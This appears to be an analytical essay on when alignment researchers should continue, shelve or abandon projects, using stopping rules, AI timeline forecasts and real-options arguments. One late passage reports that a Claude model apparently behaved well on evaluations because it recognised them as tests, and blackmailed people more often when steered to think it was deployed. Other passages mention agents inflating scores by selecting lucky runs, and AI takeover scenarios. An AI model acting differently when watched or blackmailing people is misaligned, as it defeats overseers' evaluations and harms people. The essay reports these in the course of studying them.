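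Their main experiment ended with a failure of this kind. They gave nine AI agents the open alignment problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. They scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents' best method scored 0.97. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best of these scored 0.23.

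Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise. The method had scored 0.78 in the small experiment, although Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), describes the method tried on Sonnet 4 as the agents' most effective.

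They suspect their implementation was at fault. The method depends on the strong model's preferences between pairs of answers, and they obtained these by making it choose A or B in a single token. They did not try letting it reason first.

When an approach fails at a new scale, the implementation may well be at fault, and one such failure is weak evidence against the approach. But almost any disappointed researcher can name something she didn't try. Her explanation is more convincing if she says in advance which change should fix the problem, makes that change, and lowers her belief in the approach further if it doesn't help. Otherwise she will blame every failure on the implementation, and her belief will never fall to the threshold for abandoning the project.

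### When the measure is biased

Random errors eventually average out, so a researcher who keeps collecting results will learn the truth. If her measure is biased, however, it shifts every result in the same direction, and more data only makes her more confident in the wrong answer.

Suppose that in each test the detector must pick which of two models has a planted objective. She expects a working detector to choose correctly 60% of the time and a useless one 50%. Each correct choice then multiplies her odds that the detector works by 1.2, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.8. Unknown to her, planting an objective leaves a side effect that even a useless detector can pick up, so a useless detector also scores 60%. If she starts out 30% sure that the detector works and it scores exactly 60%, she will be 54% sure after 50 tests and 96% sure after 200.

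She can protect herself by admitting from the start that the test may be flawed. If she gives a 20% chance to a flaw of this kind, her confidence that the method works can never rise above 68%, however many times she repeats the test, because a working method and a flawed test would produce the same score. To become more confident, she needs a different test, or a way to check this one, such as running it on a method she knows to be useless.

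*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did both for a popular tool. A sparse autoencoder breaks down a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something the model represents, such as a concept. They usually don't know the true features, so they rely on indirect measures, including how much of the variation in the activations the autoencoder can reproduce.

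The first experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. The researchers set each autoencoder to look for the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once. In the more realistic version, where some features are far more common than others, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three had found only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth had found 43%. Someone who saw only the 71% score could not have told which type had found the most features, or that three of them had missed over 90%.

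Almost all the features they did find were common. An objective that a model rarely acts on might well correspond to a rare feature, so a researcher who took the 71% as a sign of progress could grow more confident in a detector that misses the objective she wants to find.

The second experiment used real language models. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had restricted part of the training. In the most successful of these, each feature's direction started at random and had to stay close to its starting point. Its scores were close to those of the fully trained version:

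| Measure | Fully trained | Kept near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well short descriptions predict when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison is less damning than it looks, because "close" still allowed each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for real learning. Freezing the directions completely made the results clearly worse on some measures. The share of variation reproduced fell to 0.58 for one type of autoencoder, and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6 for another. The artificial features were also independent of each other, unlike those in real networks, although the paper argues that more realistic features would be even harder to recover. The paper presents its results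 as a criticism of the measures, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

For a researcher deciding whether to drop work on such a tool, these results mainly show that her earlier good scores were weaker evidence than she thought. They don't prove that the tool has failed. If a nearly random version would have scored 0.69, a score of 0.72 should hardly have raised her confidence in the tool, and she should undo most of the increase.

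A researcher can also introduce bias by choosing which results to keep. In the weak-to-strong experiment, some of the agents trained models from many random starting points, kept the one with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation. Even with a fair test, this raises the score without improving the method. If 20 versions have the same true performance and their scores differ only by luck, the best score will on average be 1.9 standard deviations above that level. With 100 versions, it will be 2.5 above.

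Testing the chosen method on new data removes this advantage. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding on tasks they had not used to develop their methods. The second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the model worse at coding. So only part of the original success generalized beyond the original dataset.

Results from small experiments sometimes carry over. In a follow-up published in August 2026, Anthropic had Claude develop training methods for ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude had not seen during development and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, a weaker Claude model worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released version, which went through Anthropic's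 full alignment training, closed 72%.

This is much better evidence than a single score on the development data, because a method that only exploited one benchmark would probably have failed on the others. But it can't rule out a flaw that all the benchmarks share. Anthropic acknowledges that such evaluations are only proxies for misalignment in real use, and it did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

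## When AI progress sets a deadline or makes the work cheaper

If AI progresses rapidly, a working detector could come too late. But the same progress could make the detector much quicker to build, which is a reason to wait.

### A constant hazard

When nobody knows the date of a deadline, the simplest model is a constant hazard of h a year. A result that takes t years arrives in time with probability e^(−ht), so the researcher can add h to her discount rate. A result four years away keeps 55% of its value at a hazard of 0.15 a year and 25% at 0.35. She can convert a forecast into a hazard with h = −ln(1 − P)/t, where P is the chance that the event happens within t years. A 50% chance within two years gives a hazard of 0.35, and a 50% chance within 4.6 years gives 0.15.

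This matters a great deal for a long project that has no value until it is finished. Suppose a project takes four years, is certain to succeed if completed and is worth 100 months of ordinary work, and the researcher would drop it if the event came first. With no hazard, she gains a net 52 months of ordinary work. With a hazard of 0.15 a year, she gains 19 months on average, and at 0.35 she loses 1.

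The hazard has much less effect on when she should quit the detector, which could succeed in any month. If developers could use the detector immediately, her stopping threshold would still be 20%, because that threshold depends only on the next month.

The hazard also hardly matters if the researcher's alternative is to look for another project. In the model of McCardle and colleagues, impatience even makes her stay with her current project longer, because it could succeed tomorrow, whereas she would first have to find a new one.

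The effect is tiny, though. If the chance of success is small, adding discounting to the earlier time-limit formula gives

1 + δ/k − e^(−δT) = δ(e^(λT) − e^(−δT)) / (λ + δ),

where δ is the monthly discount rate including the hazard, and k is the number of projects she finds per month of searching. With 8 months to completion and 1 month of search, the limit T is 3.69 months without discounting and 3.75 at a rate of 3% a month, a difference of two days. Even at 10% a month it is only 3.9.

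### A fixed date and the time needed to apply a result

Before developers can use her detector, they have to adapt it to their own models, test it and decide what to do when it finds something. If that takes a year, the deadline could arrive before the detector is in use, even if she finished it tomorrow. At a hazard of 0.15 a year, her reward of 40 is then worth 34.4. Her threshold rises from 20% to 23%, and her limit falls from 4.3 months to 2.8. At 0.35, the reward is worth 28.2 and the limit is less than three weeks. A researcher worried about deadlines may therefore gain more by agreeing in advance with a developer how to test and install the detector than by working faster.

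A fixed date, such as a planned deployment, can reverse a decision about a single project, but neither a constant hazard nor the Gittins rule accounts for one. The earlier plan, with a 3-month pilot and a 24-month main stage, was worth 3 months on average. Suppose applying the result takes another 6 months.

If deployment is certain to come in 36 months, she has to finish within 30. The plan takes 27, so it is still worth the full 3 months. If deployment comes in 32 months, she has to finish within 26, and the plan is worthless. If she instead assumed a constant hazard with an average wait of 36 months, the plan would lose 2.1 months on average, and she would reject a project that is worth 3 months when deployment is certain to come at 36.

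A close deadline can also be a reason to stay with a project beyond its usual limit. Suppose a success would be useful only within the next 5 months, each project has a 5% chance of being feasible, and finding a new one takes a month. If she quit at the usual limit of 3.7 months and searched for a new project, she would have about nine days to work on it, and her total chance of success would be 2.0%, compared with 2.3% if she stayed for all 5 months. With 6 months left, working on two projects for two and a half months each is very slightly better than staying with one.

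### How far apart the forecasts are

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes detailed predictions and has revised them repeatedly. Its December 2025 model predicted an automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, according to 一色 in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. An automated coder is a system that a leading AI company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his own median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

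A larger change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given an even chance of such AI arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

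The table converts some of these forecasts into hazards, counting from when each appeared and treating a central date as an even chance.

| Forecast | Hazard per year | Value kept by a result one year away | Value kept by a result four years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence in July 2034 (December 2025) | 0.08 | 92% | 72% |
| Even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (August 2026) | 0.29 | 75% | 31% |
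| 35% chance of expert-beating AI before 2028 (November 2026) | 0.38 | 69% | 22% |
| 65% chance of the same (November 2026) | 0.92 | 40% | 3% |

These milestones differ, and the deadline for a detector may not match any of them. A company might want the detector before it lets AI researchers train their successors, so the deadline could come before the milestone. If people keep such systems under control for several years, the detector could still be useful long after the milestone.

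The November forecast also depends heavily on a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which Lifland and colleagues name as the biggest single reason for the change. They infer from it that AI is now speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Their main model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027 as the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, but extrapolating from employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028.

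A researcher who doesn't know which forecast to believe should average the values that remain under each one, rather than the hazards. If she gives equal weight to hazards of 0.15 and 0.9 a year, a result four years away keeps 55% of its value under the first and 3% under the second, or 29% on average. Most of that 29% comes from the possibility that the pessimistic forecast is wrong. Using the average hazard of 0.525 would leave only 12%.

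### Waiting for cheaper research

Suppose a result is worth 40 months of ordinary work. Producing it would take 24 months of work now but only 6 in a year, because AI systems will do most of the work by then. For now, this calculation ignores the calendar time that the work takes. Producing the result now gains 16 months. Waiting gains 34 if the result is still useful in a year, so waiting is better if 34e^(−12h) is above 16, where h is now the hazard per month. The break-even hazard is 6.3% a month, or about 0.75 a year. If the work required only halves, to 12 months, waiting is better up to a hazard of 4.7% a month.

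These figures suit a project that needs a lot of computing time or many people working at once. If the 24 months are one person's labour, someone who starts now finishes in month 24, while someone who waits a year and then works for 6 months finishes in month 18, so waiting is better whatever the hazard.

She could also start now and use the AI systems when they arrive. After a year she would be halfway through, and the second half would take 3 months, so she would finish in month 15. That is 3 months sooner than if she waited, but it takes 9 more months of her own work. With a reward of 40, starting now is worth it only if there is more than about a 22% chance that the deadline falls between months 15 and 18.

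Two mistakes make waiting look better than it is. One is to forget that AI may also speed up the researcher's other work. If everything she does becomes four times as fast, a 24-month project will take 6 months, but in those 6 months she could do as much other work as she now does in 24, so she gains nothing by waiting. Waiting helps only if AI speeds up the project more than her other work.

The other mistake is to estimate the hazard and the reduction in work separately, although both depend on how fast AI improves. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. If progress is fast, the work shrinks to 6 months, but there is a 60% chance that the result is useless by then. If progress is slow, the work still takes 24 months and the result is still useful. The expected gain from waiting is 0.4 × 34 = 13.6 months if progress is fast and 16 if it is slow. The average is 14.8, which is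 less than the 16 from starting now. If she had treated the two as independent, with a 30% chance of the deadline and a 50% chance that the work shrinks, she would have expected to gain 17.5 months from waiting and wrongly delayed the project.

The difference between shelving a project and abandoning it also matters when AI could speed up the work. After 4.3 months without success, the researcher stops work on the detector because her belief that it is feasible has fallen to 20%. If AI later makes the work four times as fast, the success rate of a feasible detector rises from 0.125 a month to 0.5, and her threshold falls to 5%. She should then resume work for up to 3.1 months, which gains her 3.5 months on average. If this happens in a year and the hazard is 0.35, the shelved project is worth 2.5 months today, more than the 1.0 month it was worth at the start.

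But if a good test had lowered her belief to 2%, it would still be below the new threshold, and she should abandon the project. A project is worth shelving if she stopped because the work cost too much and she expects that cost to fall. She can then write down her current belief and what would make her resume.

### How much research AI systems can do so far

The example assumed that AI would make the detector four times as fast to build, but AI companies' own figures show that the gains are uneven. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher several days, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

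OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published that November, estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers have learned which tasks suit an agent, the success rate will rise even when the agents stay the same, which may explain some of the improvement.

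A success rate of 46% also doesn't cut the work by 46%, because someone has to check the results. Work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the task herself if the agent failed. At a success rate of 46%, she spends 2.1 hours on average and saves 29% of her time. At 23%, she would save only 6%. The time saved can therefore grow faster than the success rate, but at OpenAI's current rates she would not come close to a fourfold speed-up.

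The best independent company-wide evidence comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the cause. It attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but considers that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

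In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because speeding up one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A researcher should be just as careful with her own impression of how much faster she works. If she feels 12 times as fast and uses that figure to calculate her threshold for abandoning the detector, the threshold falls below 2% and she will hardly ever quit.

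Outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence because Anthropic removed much of it from the published report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

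The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from inside the companies to estimate how long a real research task can be if agents are to succeed 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, far below what benchmarks suggest. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam's figures don't contradict METR's, because a company can speed up a good deal by using assistants that still fail at most long tasks. But they are evidence against assuming that an AI system could soon take over an eight-month project without supervision.

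Evidence about alignment research is thinner. Infobae reports that OpenAI's safety-monitoring researchers credited people with every idea they named behind their part of the two latest models, while some colleagues who work on the first stage of training had begun to develop ideas in conversation with an AI system. Wen and colleagues' agents closed almost the whole performance gap in small weak-to-strong experiments, but one of the agents' methods did not measurably improve a production model.

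Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, attributes the difference to how clearly someone can specify a task and how easily they can check the output. Running a known test on a new model is easy on both counts, and in March 2026 he expected AI to do nearly all such work in alignment within 6 to 12 months. He expected AI to help much less with turning a vague worry into a precise question, perhaps doubling the speed, and less still with deciding which questions matter. He believes most of the agendas he works on are stuck at finding a precise question, though he admits he has little quantitative evidence about that stage. OpenAI's October figures suggest that his forecast for routine work was optimistic.

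### What an unfinished agenda is worth

If AI systems will do much of the later work, a project that humans don't have time to finish may still have salvage value. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that people can use even a very incomplete agenda to direct future AI systems to a problem. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. The better people understand the problem, the better they can direct the AI, so partial progress is valuable even on work that would take humans decades. His main example is agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions.

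In the stopping model, salvage value can either shorten or lengthen a project. Let S be the salvage value if she stops now. A success adds R − S, so she should continue as long as p·λ·(R − S) plus the amount another month's work would add to S is above 1. If the detector has test models worth 8 months to somebody else and further work wouldn't add to their value, her limit falls from 4.3 months to 2.0, because she can already collect much of the value by stopping. If S starts at zero and each month's work adds 0.25, her limit rises to 6.7 months. Nesov's argument therefore supports continuing only while the work is still producing something a successor could use.

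In a reply to the post, Charbel-Raphaël estimates that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. He writes that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but the hours spent on it could have gone into safety work on existing systems. If the agenda is mistaken, passing it on could entrench bad ideas. He also suspects that the argument appeals to theorists because it justifies what they already do.

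His factor of ten is a guess, but it gives a useful test. If a month of theoretical work would be worth three months of ordinary work given plenty of time, dividing by ten leaves only 0.3 months, and the researcher should drop it. It would have to be worth more than ten months of ordinary work before the division to justify continuing. If the 0.25 in the detector example were also ten times too high, her limit would be 4.5 months, hardly longer than with no salvage value.

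Nikola Jurkovic argues that if the leaders of AI companies don't respect a research agenda, their AI agents probably won't pursue it, and the work already done on it will have been wasted. He recommends that researchers focus on credibility and on a widely accepted account of how the agenda would help. johnswentworth replies that company leaders will matter little, because outsiders will have access to nearly the same models and can direct them as they like. Lucas Teixeira objects that the companies would still have far more computing power, and Thane Ruthenis objects that they might stop selling their best models.

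The later evidence favours the objections. The Indian Express reports that METR linked the acceleration at Anthropic to models the company had not released. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI services a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Few independent researchers could pay that. They may need less, since theoretical work takes fewer experiments, but a researcher who hopes AI will finish her agenda would still need funding for it.

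Jurkovic also recommends delaying engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes little effort compared with other work. In the four-part version of the detector, the last two parts, making the method fast enough and building a full set of test models, are mostly engineering and take 5 of the 8 months. Suppose the first two parts have succeeded, and in a year AI will do the rest in a tenth of the time. The researcher would get the result sooner by finishing now, but waiting would save her most of the work. The two options are equally good at a hazard of about 0.23 a year, so she should shelve the engineering if the hazard is 0.15 and do it herself now if it is 0.35.

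The uncertain parts are still worth testing right away. A commenter called Mis-Understandings adds that the most useful things to hand over are a way to verify the approach and information about whether it can work. Both may be valuable even if the method fails, provided she records why.

### Whether short timelines deserve more weight

A short timeline raises the risk that a result comes too late, but research that arrives in time might do more good if advanced AI comes soon, because fewer people will have worked on the problem. Some people conclude that researchers should concentrate on short timelines even if they think them unlikely.

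Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines this argument by comparing worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better, and the note's two authors think this future would be best on the 2035 timeline. In 2027 there is a greater risk that a few people seize power, and by 2045 authoritarian countries are likely to have more influence. The future is worth 29% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one by one author's estimates, and 54% more by the other's. A researcher would therefore be justified in concentrating on 2027 only if she could reduce the risk of takeover by at least that much more on that timeline than on the 2035 one.

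Suppose a researcher can choose between a quick project and a slow one. The quick project takes one year and is worth 10 months whether advanced AI comes in 2027 or 2035. The slow one takes four years and is worth 30 months, but only if advanced AI comes in 2035. She should choose the quick project if she thinks the chance of the 2027 timeline is above 67%. If the quick project would reduce risk by 50% more on that timeline, the break-even chance falls to 57%. If she also allows for the future being less valuable on that timeline, the break-even chance rises to 63% on one author's figures and 67% on the other's, so there is almost no case left for giving the 2027 timeline extra weight.

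Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately probably achieve the required reduction in risk and should concentrate on shorter timelines. Funders have more reason to plan for 2035, because it is hard to spend large sums well in a year or two. For work that would improve the future in other ways, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, Forethought tentatively favours focusing on timelines of more than ten years, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if timelines are that long.

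The note describes itself as rough and several of its inputs as "illegible guesses". It says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put the best future on the short timeline instead. A researcher can hardly choose a project based on the 29% or the 54%, but she can consider how valuable her result would be on each timeline before multiplying by the chance of finishing in time.

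## When the value of success cannot be stated in advance

Every calculation so far has assumed that the researcher can put a figure on R and recognize success. She can do neither when the goal is looser than the detector's, such as "understand how models represent their objectives". Nobody can say what that understanding would be worth, and almost any result could count as a step toward it.

### Projects that never quite fail

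*What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) argues that firms misuse real-options reasoning when their goals are open-ended. The owner of a share option can't influence the share price, and she has to decide by a fixed date whether to exercise it. A firm developing a new technology learns what the technology is worth only by working on it. The firm can also change the design or look for other customers, and its option has no expiry date.

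Managers have to conclude that a project has failed before they can refuse to fund its next stage, and Adner and Levinthal think managers can never strictly reach that conclusion. They compare the problem to Karl Popper's view that experiments can refute a hypothesis but never prove it. Projects reverse this, because one success proves that a technology can work, but a missed milestone doesn't prove that it would have failed with more time or in another market.

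Incentives make this worse. An executive with many projects loses little by dropping one, but the managers running it may see their careers suffer if it is dropped, and they often don't know what else the firm could do with the money. At one firm, managers told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally agreed to end but kept granting more time.

An invented example shows how much time this can waste. A team tests variants of a method in three-month pilots, and a pass is worth 24 months. There is a 50% chance that the general approach is sound. If it is, each variant has a 50% chance of passing. If it isn't, none will pass.

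| Variants the team will try before giving up | Expected net gain (months) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 3.4 |
| 6 | −0.1 |
| 12 | −9.0 |

After two failures, the chance that the approach is sound has fallen to 20% and the next variant has only a 10% chance of passing, so the team should stop. But the team can still truthfully say that the approach might work. If it continues until a three-year grant runs out, a project that looked worth 3.8 months loses 9 months on average.

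Adner and Levinthal propose restricting a project from the start with milestones, strict deadlines and a narrow choice of markets. They admit that strict limits waste the unforeseen uses that failed experiments often reveal. They therefore think real options suit an overseas factory or a licence better than a new technology with many possible uses. Most alignment agendas are more like the new technology than the factory or the licence.

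### The reply

McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, object that abandonment is only one kind of flexibility. A firm can also delay a project, change its size or use the results for something else. They add that criteria fixed at the start reflect only what the firm knew then. In their example, a firm sends a ship up an uncharted river to look for gold. The gold turns out to be closer to the coast than expected, so the firm builds a railway to reach it.

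They also deny that ending a project requires criteria fixed in advance. Earlier research found that it helps to bring in new managers, announce a spending limit publicly, or have one group start projects and another evaluate them. McGrath advised a team planning a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth services for public places. The team switched to small markets where customers would pay from the beginning. The company later closed the venture and moved the work into an existing business unit, which was easier because the company had spent less.

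Adner and Levinthal (2004) reply in *Real options and real tradeoffs* that their critics treat a real tradeoff as a mere problem of implementation. They seem to be right, since nothing on McGrath and her co-authors' list lets a team follow every promising side result and still stop reliably.

Later evidence partly supports both sides. *Real Options Logic Revisited*, a study of product innovation, found that firms that allocated resources in sequence had higher sales of new products. Neither starting with a small commitment nor moving resources between projects had a direct effect on its own. These findings are correlational, and sales are a poor guide to the value of research that isn't sold.

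A team can also drift without making an obvious mistake. *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes* (Adner, 2007) describes a "rational escalation" in firms with sunk costs. Suppose a project is expected to take 20 months and be worth 30. After 15 months its expected value has fallen to 8, but finishing takes only 5 more months, so the team continues. Five months later the goal has shifted, and finishing again takes 5 months for a benefit of 8. Each decision to continue is correct if the estimates are, yet the team will have spent 25 months on something worth 8.

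McGrath and her co-authors' best point for alignment is that a failed project can produce something valuable. But a new use is a reason to start a new project, and it doesn't show that the old one is succeeding. Suppose the detector fails but reveals that a model represents whether someone is testing it. The researcher can close the detector project, give the new idea its own belief, reward and time limit, and compare it with her outside option. The Bluetooth venture ended roughly this way. If a team can't name any result that would make it stop, its funder should assume it will use the whole grant. In the example, that means valuing the project at −9 months rather than 3.8.

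### Proxy tasks or curiosity

The same problem underlies a dispute about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why it gave up that aim and now wants most projects to have a "North Star" and a proxy task. The North Star is a goal that would help the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence) go well, such as finding hidden goals in future systems. The proxy task is an objective test on today's models, such as planting a goal in one and asking colleagues who don't know what it is to find it. A proxy task is good enough if succeeding at it would convince the researcher that she was closer to the North Star.

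The team's evidence comes mostly from its own projects. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations, but it could not tell from a smaller error what the tool was good for. It learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders would cope better with unfamiliar data, which was largely false. The autoencoders were useful for discovering unexpected things inside models, but not useful enough to justify the field's investment, so the team gave them lower priority.

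Google DeepMind also allows projects driven by curiosity, but with a time limit. The team aims for two weeks, after which the researcher should look for a task that could confirm her insight. If she can't find one, she should move on or take one extension, also with a time limit. Under more lenient guidance in an appendix, she can continue if she still has ideas or sees signs of progress.

In the comments, a critic whom others call Richard replies that choosing research for its expected impact steers people away from important science. In a version of this claim that he calls provocative, he writes that for the most important breakthroughs it is "nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for them in advance", where a theory of change is an account of how a piece of work will lead to some benefit. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change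 the world before they had come up with those theories. He later says he wants more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, as opposed to engineering.

The two sides make different assumptions about rewards. Google DeepMind believes that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps. If so, a researcher can estimate R from her results along the way, and a project with no results she can check is probably worth little. The team also gives extra weight to work that produces benefits within a few years. Richard's argument holds only if a few discoveries account for much of the total value and nobody can recognise them early. R would then be unknown for the projects that matter most, and a researcher who required an estimate would reject them.

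Neither side has much evidence. The argument from Newton's and Darwin's successes leaves out everyone who followed their curiosity for years and found nothing. Google DeepMind's experience covers one field over a few years, and its own essay contains a counterexample. A project supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to this character. That led to concrete tests, such as whether strengthening the direction makes a model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks from the start. It thinks Lindsey's team can relax the rules because the team has early access to new models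 and unusually good judgement.

Google DeepMind accepts that basic science may have "heavier tails", with more of its value coming from rare and very large successes, and it wants some researchers to pursue it. But it expects the field to have too much of this work already, because researchers enjoy it. One commenter suggests a reasonable exception to the proxy-task rule for a researcher who can explain why her goal makes a proxy task hard to find and why she expects to make progress anyway. Another points out that curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that created the danger, so R could be large and negative.

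### When a few ideas carry most of the value

Suppose the detector's reward of 40 is an average. There is a 95% chance that a working detector would be worth 15 months, and a 5% chance that it would open up a new science of model objectives and be worth 515. The stopping threshold is still 20%, because the calculation uses only the average. But nearly two thirds of that average comes from the 5% chance, which is little more than a guess, and few people could say with any confidence whether it should be 2% or 10%. If it is 2%, the average falls to 25 and the threshold rises to 32%, so the researcher shouldn't start. If it is 10%, the average is 65 and she should work for up to 8.9 months.

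Extreme rewards are also a reason to try many ideas briefly, even if a researcher can only assess each one roughly. If every idea were worth between 10 and 30 months, with an average of 20, the best would be worth only 50% more than the average, and she might as well pick one and start work. If one idea in 50 is worth 1,000 months and the rest are worth nothing, the average is still 20, but the right idea is worth 50 times that.

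Suppose a thorough study takes 6 months and always shows whether an idea is one of the great ones. A researcher who studies ideas at random would need 25 years, on average, to find one. She could instead give each idea a two-week test and study only those that pass. The table assumes that 5% of worthless ideas pass.

| Share of great ideas that pass the two-week test | Average time to find a great idea |
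|---|---|
| 80% | 4.6 years |
| 50% | 7.1 years |
| 20% | 17 years |
| 5% | 67 years |
| 0% | never |

Quick rejection helps even if the test throws out most of the great ideas, as long as more than about 13.5% of them pass. Richard's argument against short time limits therefore holds only if great ideas do almost as badly on these tests as worthless ones. It is not enough that early tests often miss breakthroughs.

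A company that shows two versions of a web page to a few thousand visitors measures the same sales it hopes to increase later, so a very good version will probably stand out. A two-week research test, however, usually measures something people already know how to value, so an idea that would change what they value may score badly. If such ideas do score badly, more short tests won't help, because the same ideas will fail all of them.

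The field could look back at its best ideas and count how many would have passed a two-week test. The Assistant project might well have failed, but another of Lindsey's projects probably would have passed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use, and it blackmailed people more often. Suppressing its awareness of being tested raised the measured rate of misalignment to about 8%. Two cases are too few to show whether the share of the best ideas that would have passed is nearer 50% or 5%, but a longer list might.

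### When the probabilities are a range

A researcher with an open-ended agenda may not have a single probability of success either. She might think it lies between 25% and 40% and have no reason to prefer any figure in that range. One cautious response is to choose the plan whose lowest expected value across the range is highest.

For the original detector, this means the researcher should act on her lowest belief, which starts at 25%, and quit after 2.3 months, when it falls to the 20% threshold. Someone who started with a single belief of 40% would continue for 7.8 months.

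*Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (Epstein and Ji, 2019) studies a decision-maker who has a range of beliefs, guards against the worst case among them, and can pay to watch a noisy signal for as long as she likes before she acts. It shows that she should stop watching if people who each held a single belief from her range would all stop. But stopping can also be best for her when all of them would continue.

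An example, not taken from their paper, shows how this can happen. Exactly one of two methods, A and B, works, and choosing the right one is worth 20 months. A researcher puts the chance that A works anywhere between 30% and 70%. She could instead take an ordinary project worth 13 months. A one-month test would point to the right method 80% of the time.

She should run the test if she holds any single belief in the range, because it would gain her more than a month on average, but not if she guards against the worst case. If the test points to A, the worst case is that she started at 30%. The chance that A is right is then 63%, so choosing A is worth only 12.6 months and she would take the ordinary project. If the test points to B, the worst case is that she started at 70%, and she would again take the ordinary project. Because the result wouldn't change her choice, she skips the test and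 saves the month.

No single belief would justify that much pessimism about both results. If she could commit beforehand to following the test, she would choose correctly 80% of the time whatever the true probability, and gain 15 months after deducting the cost of the test. Epstein and Ji rule out such a commitment by requiring that the best plan at the start still be the best after every result. Their argument is meant for people who can't commit themselves, so a researcher who can hand the decision to a colleague, with instructions to follow the test, has no need to turn down the information.

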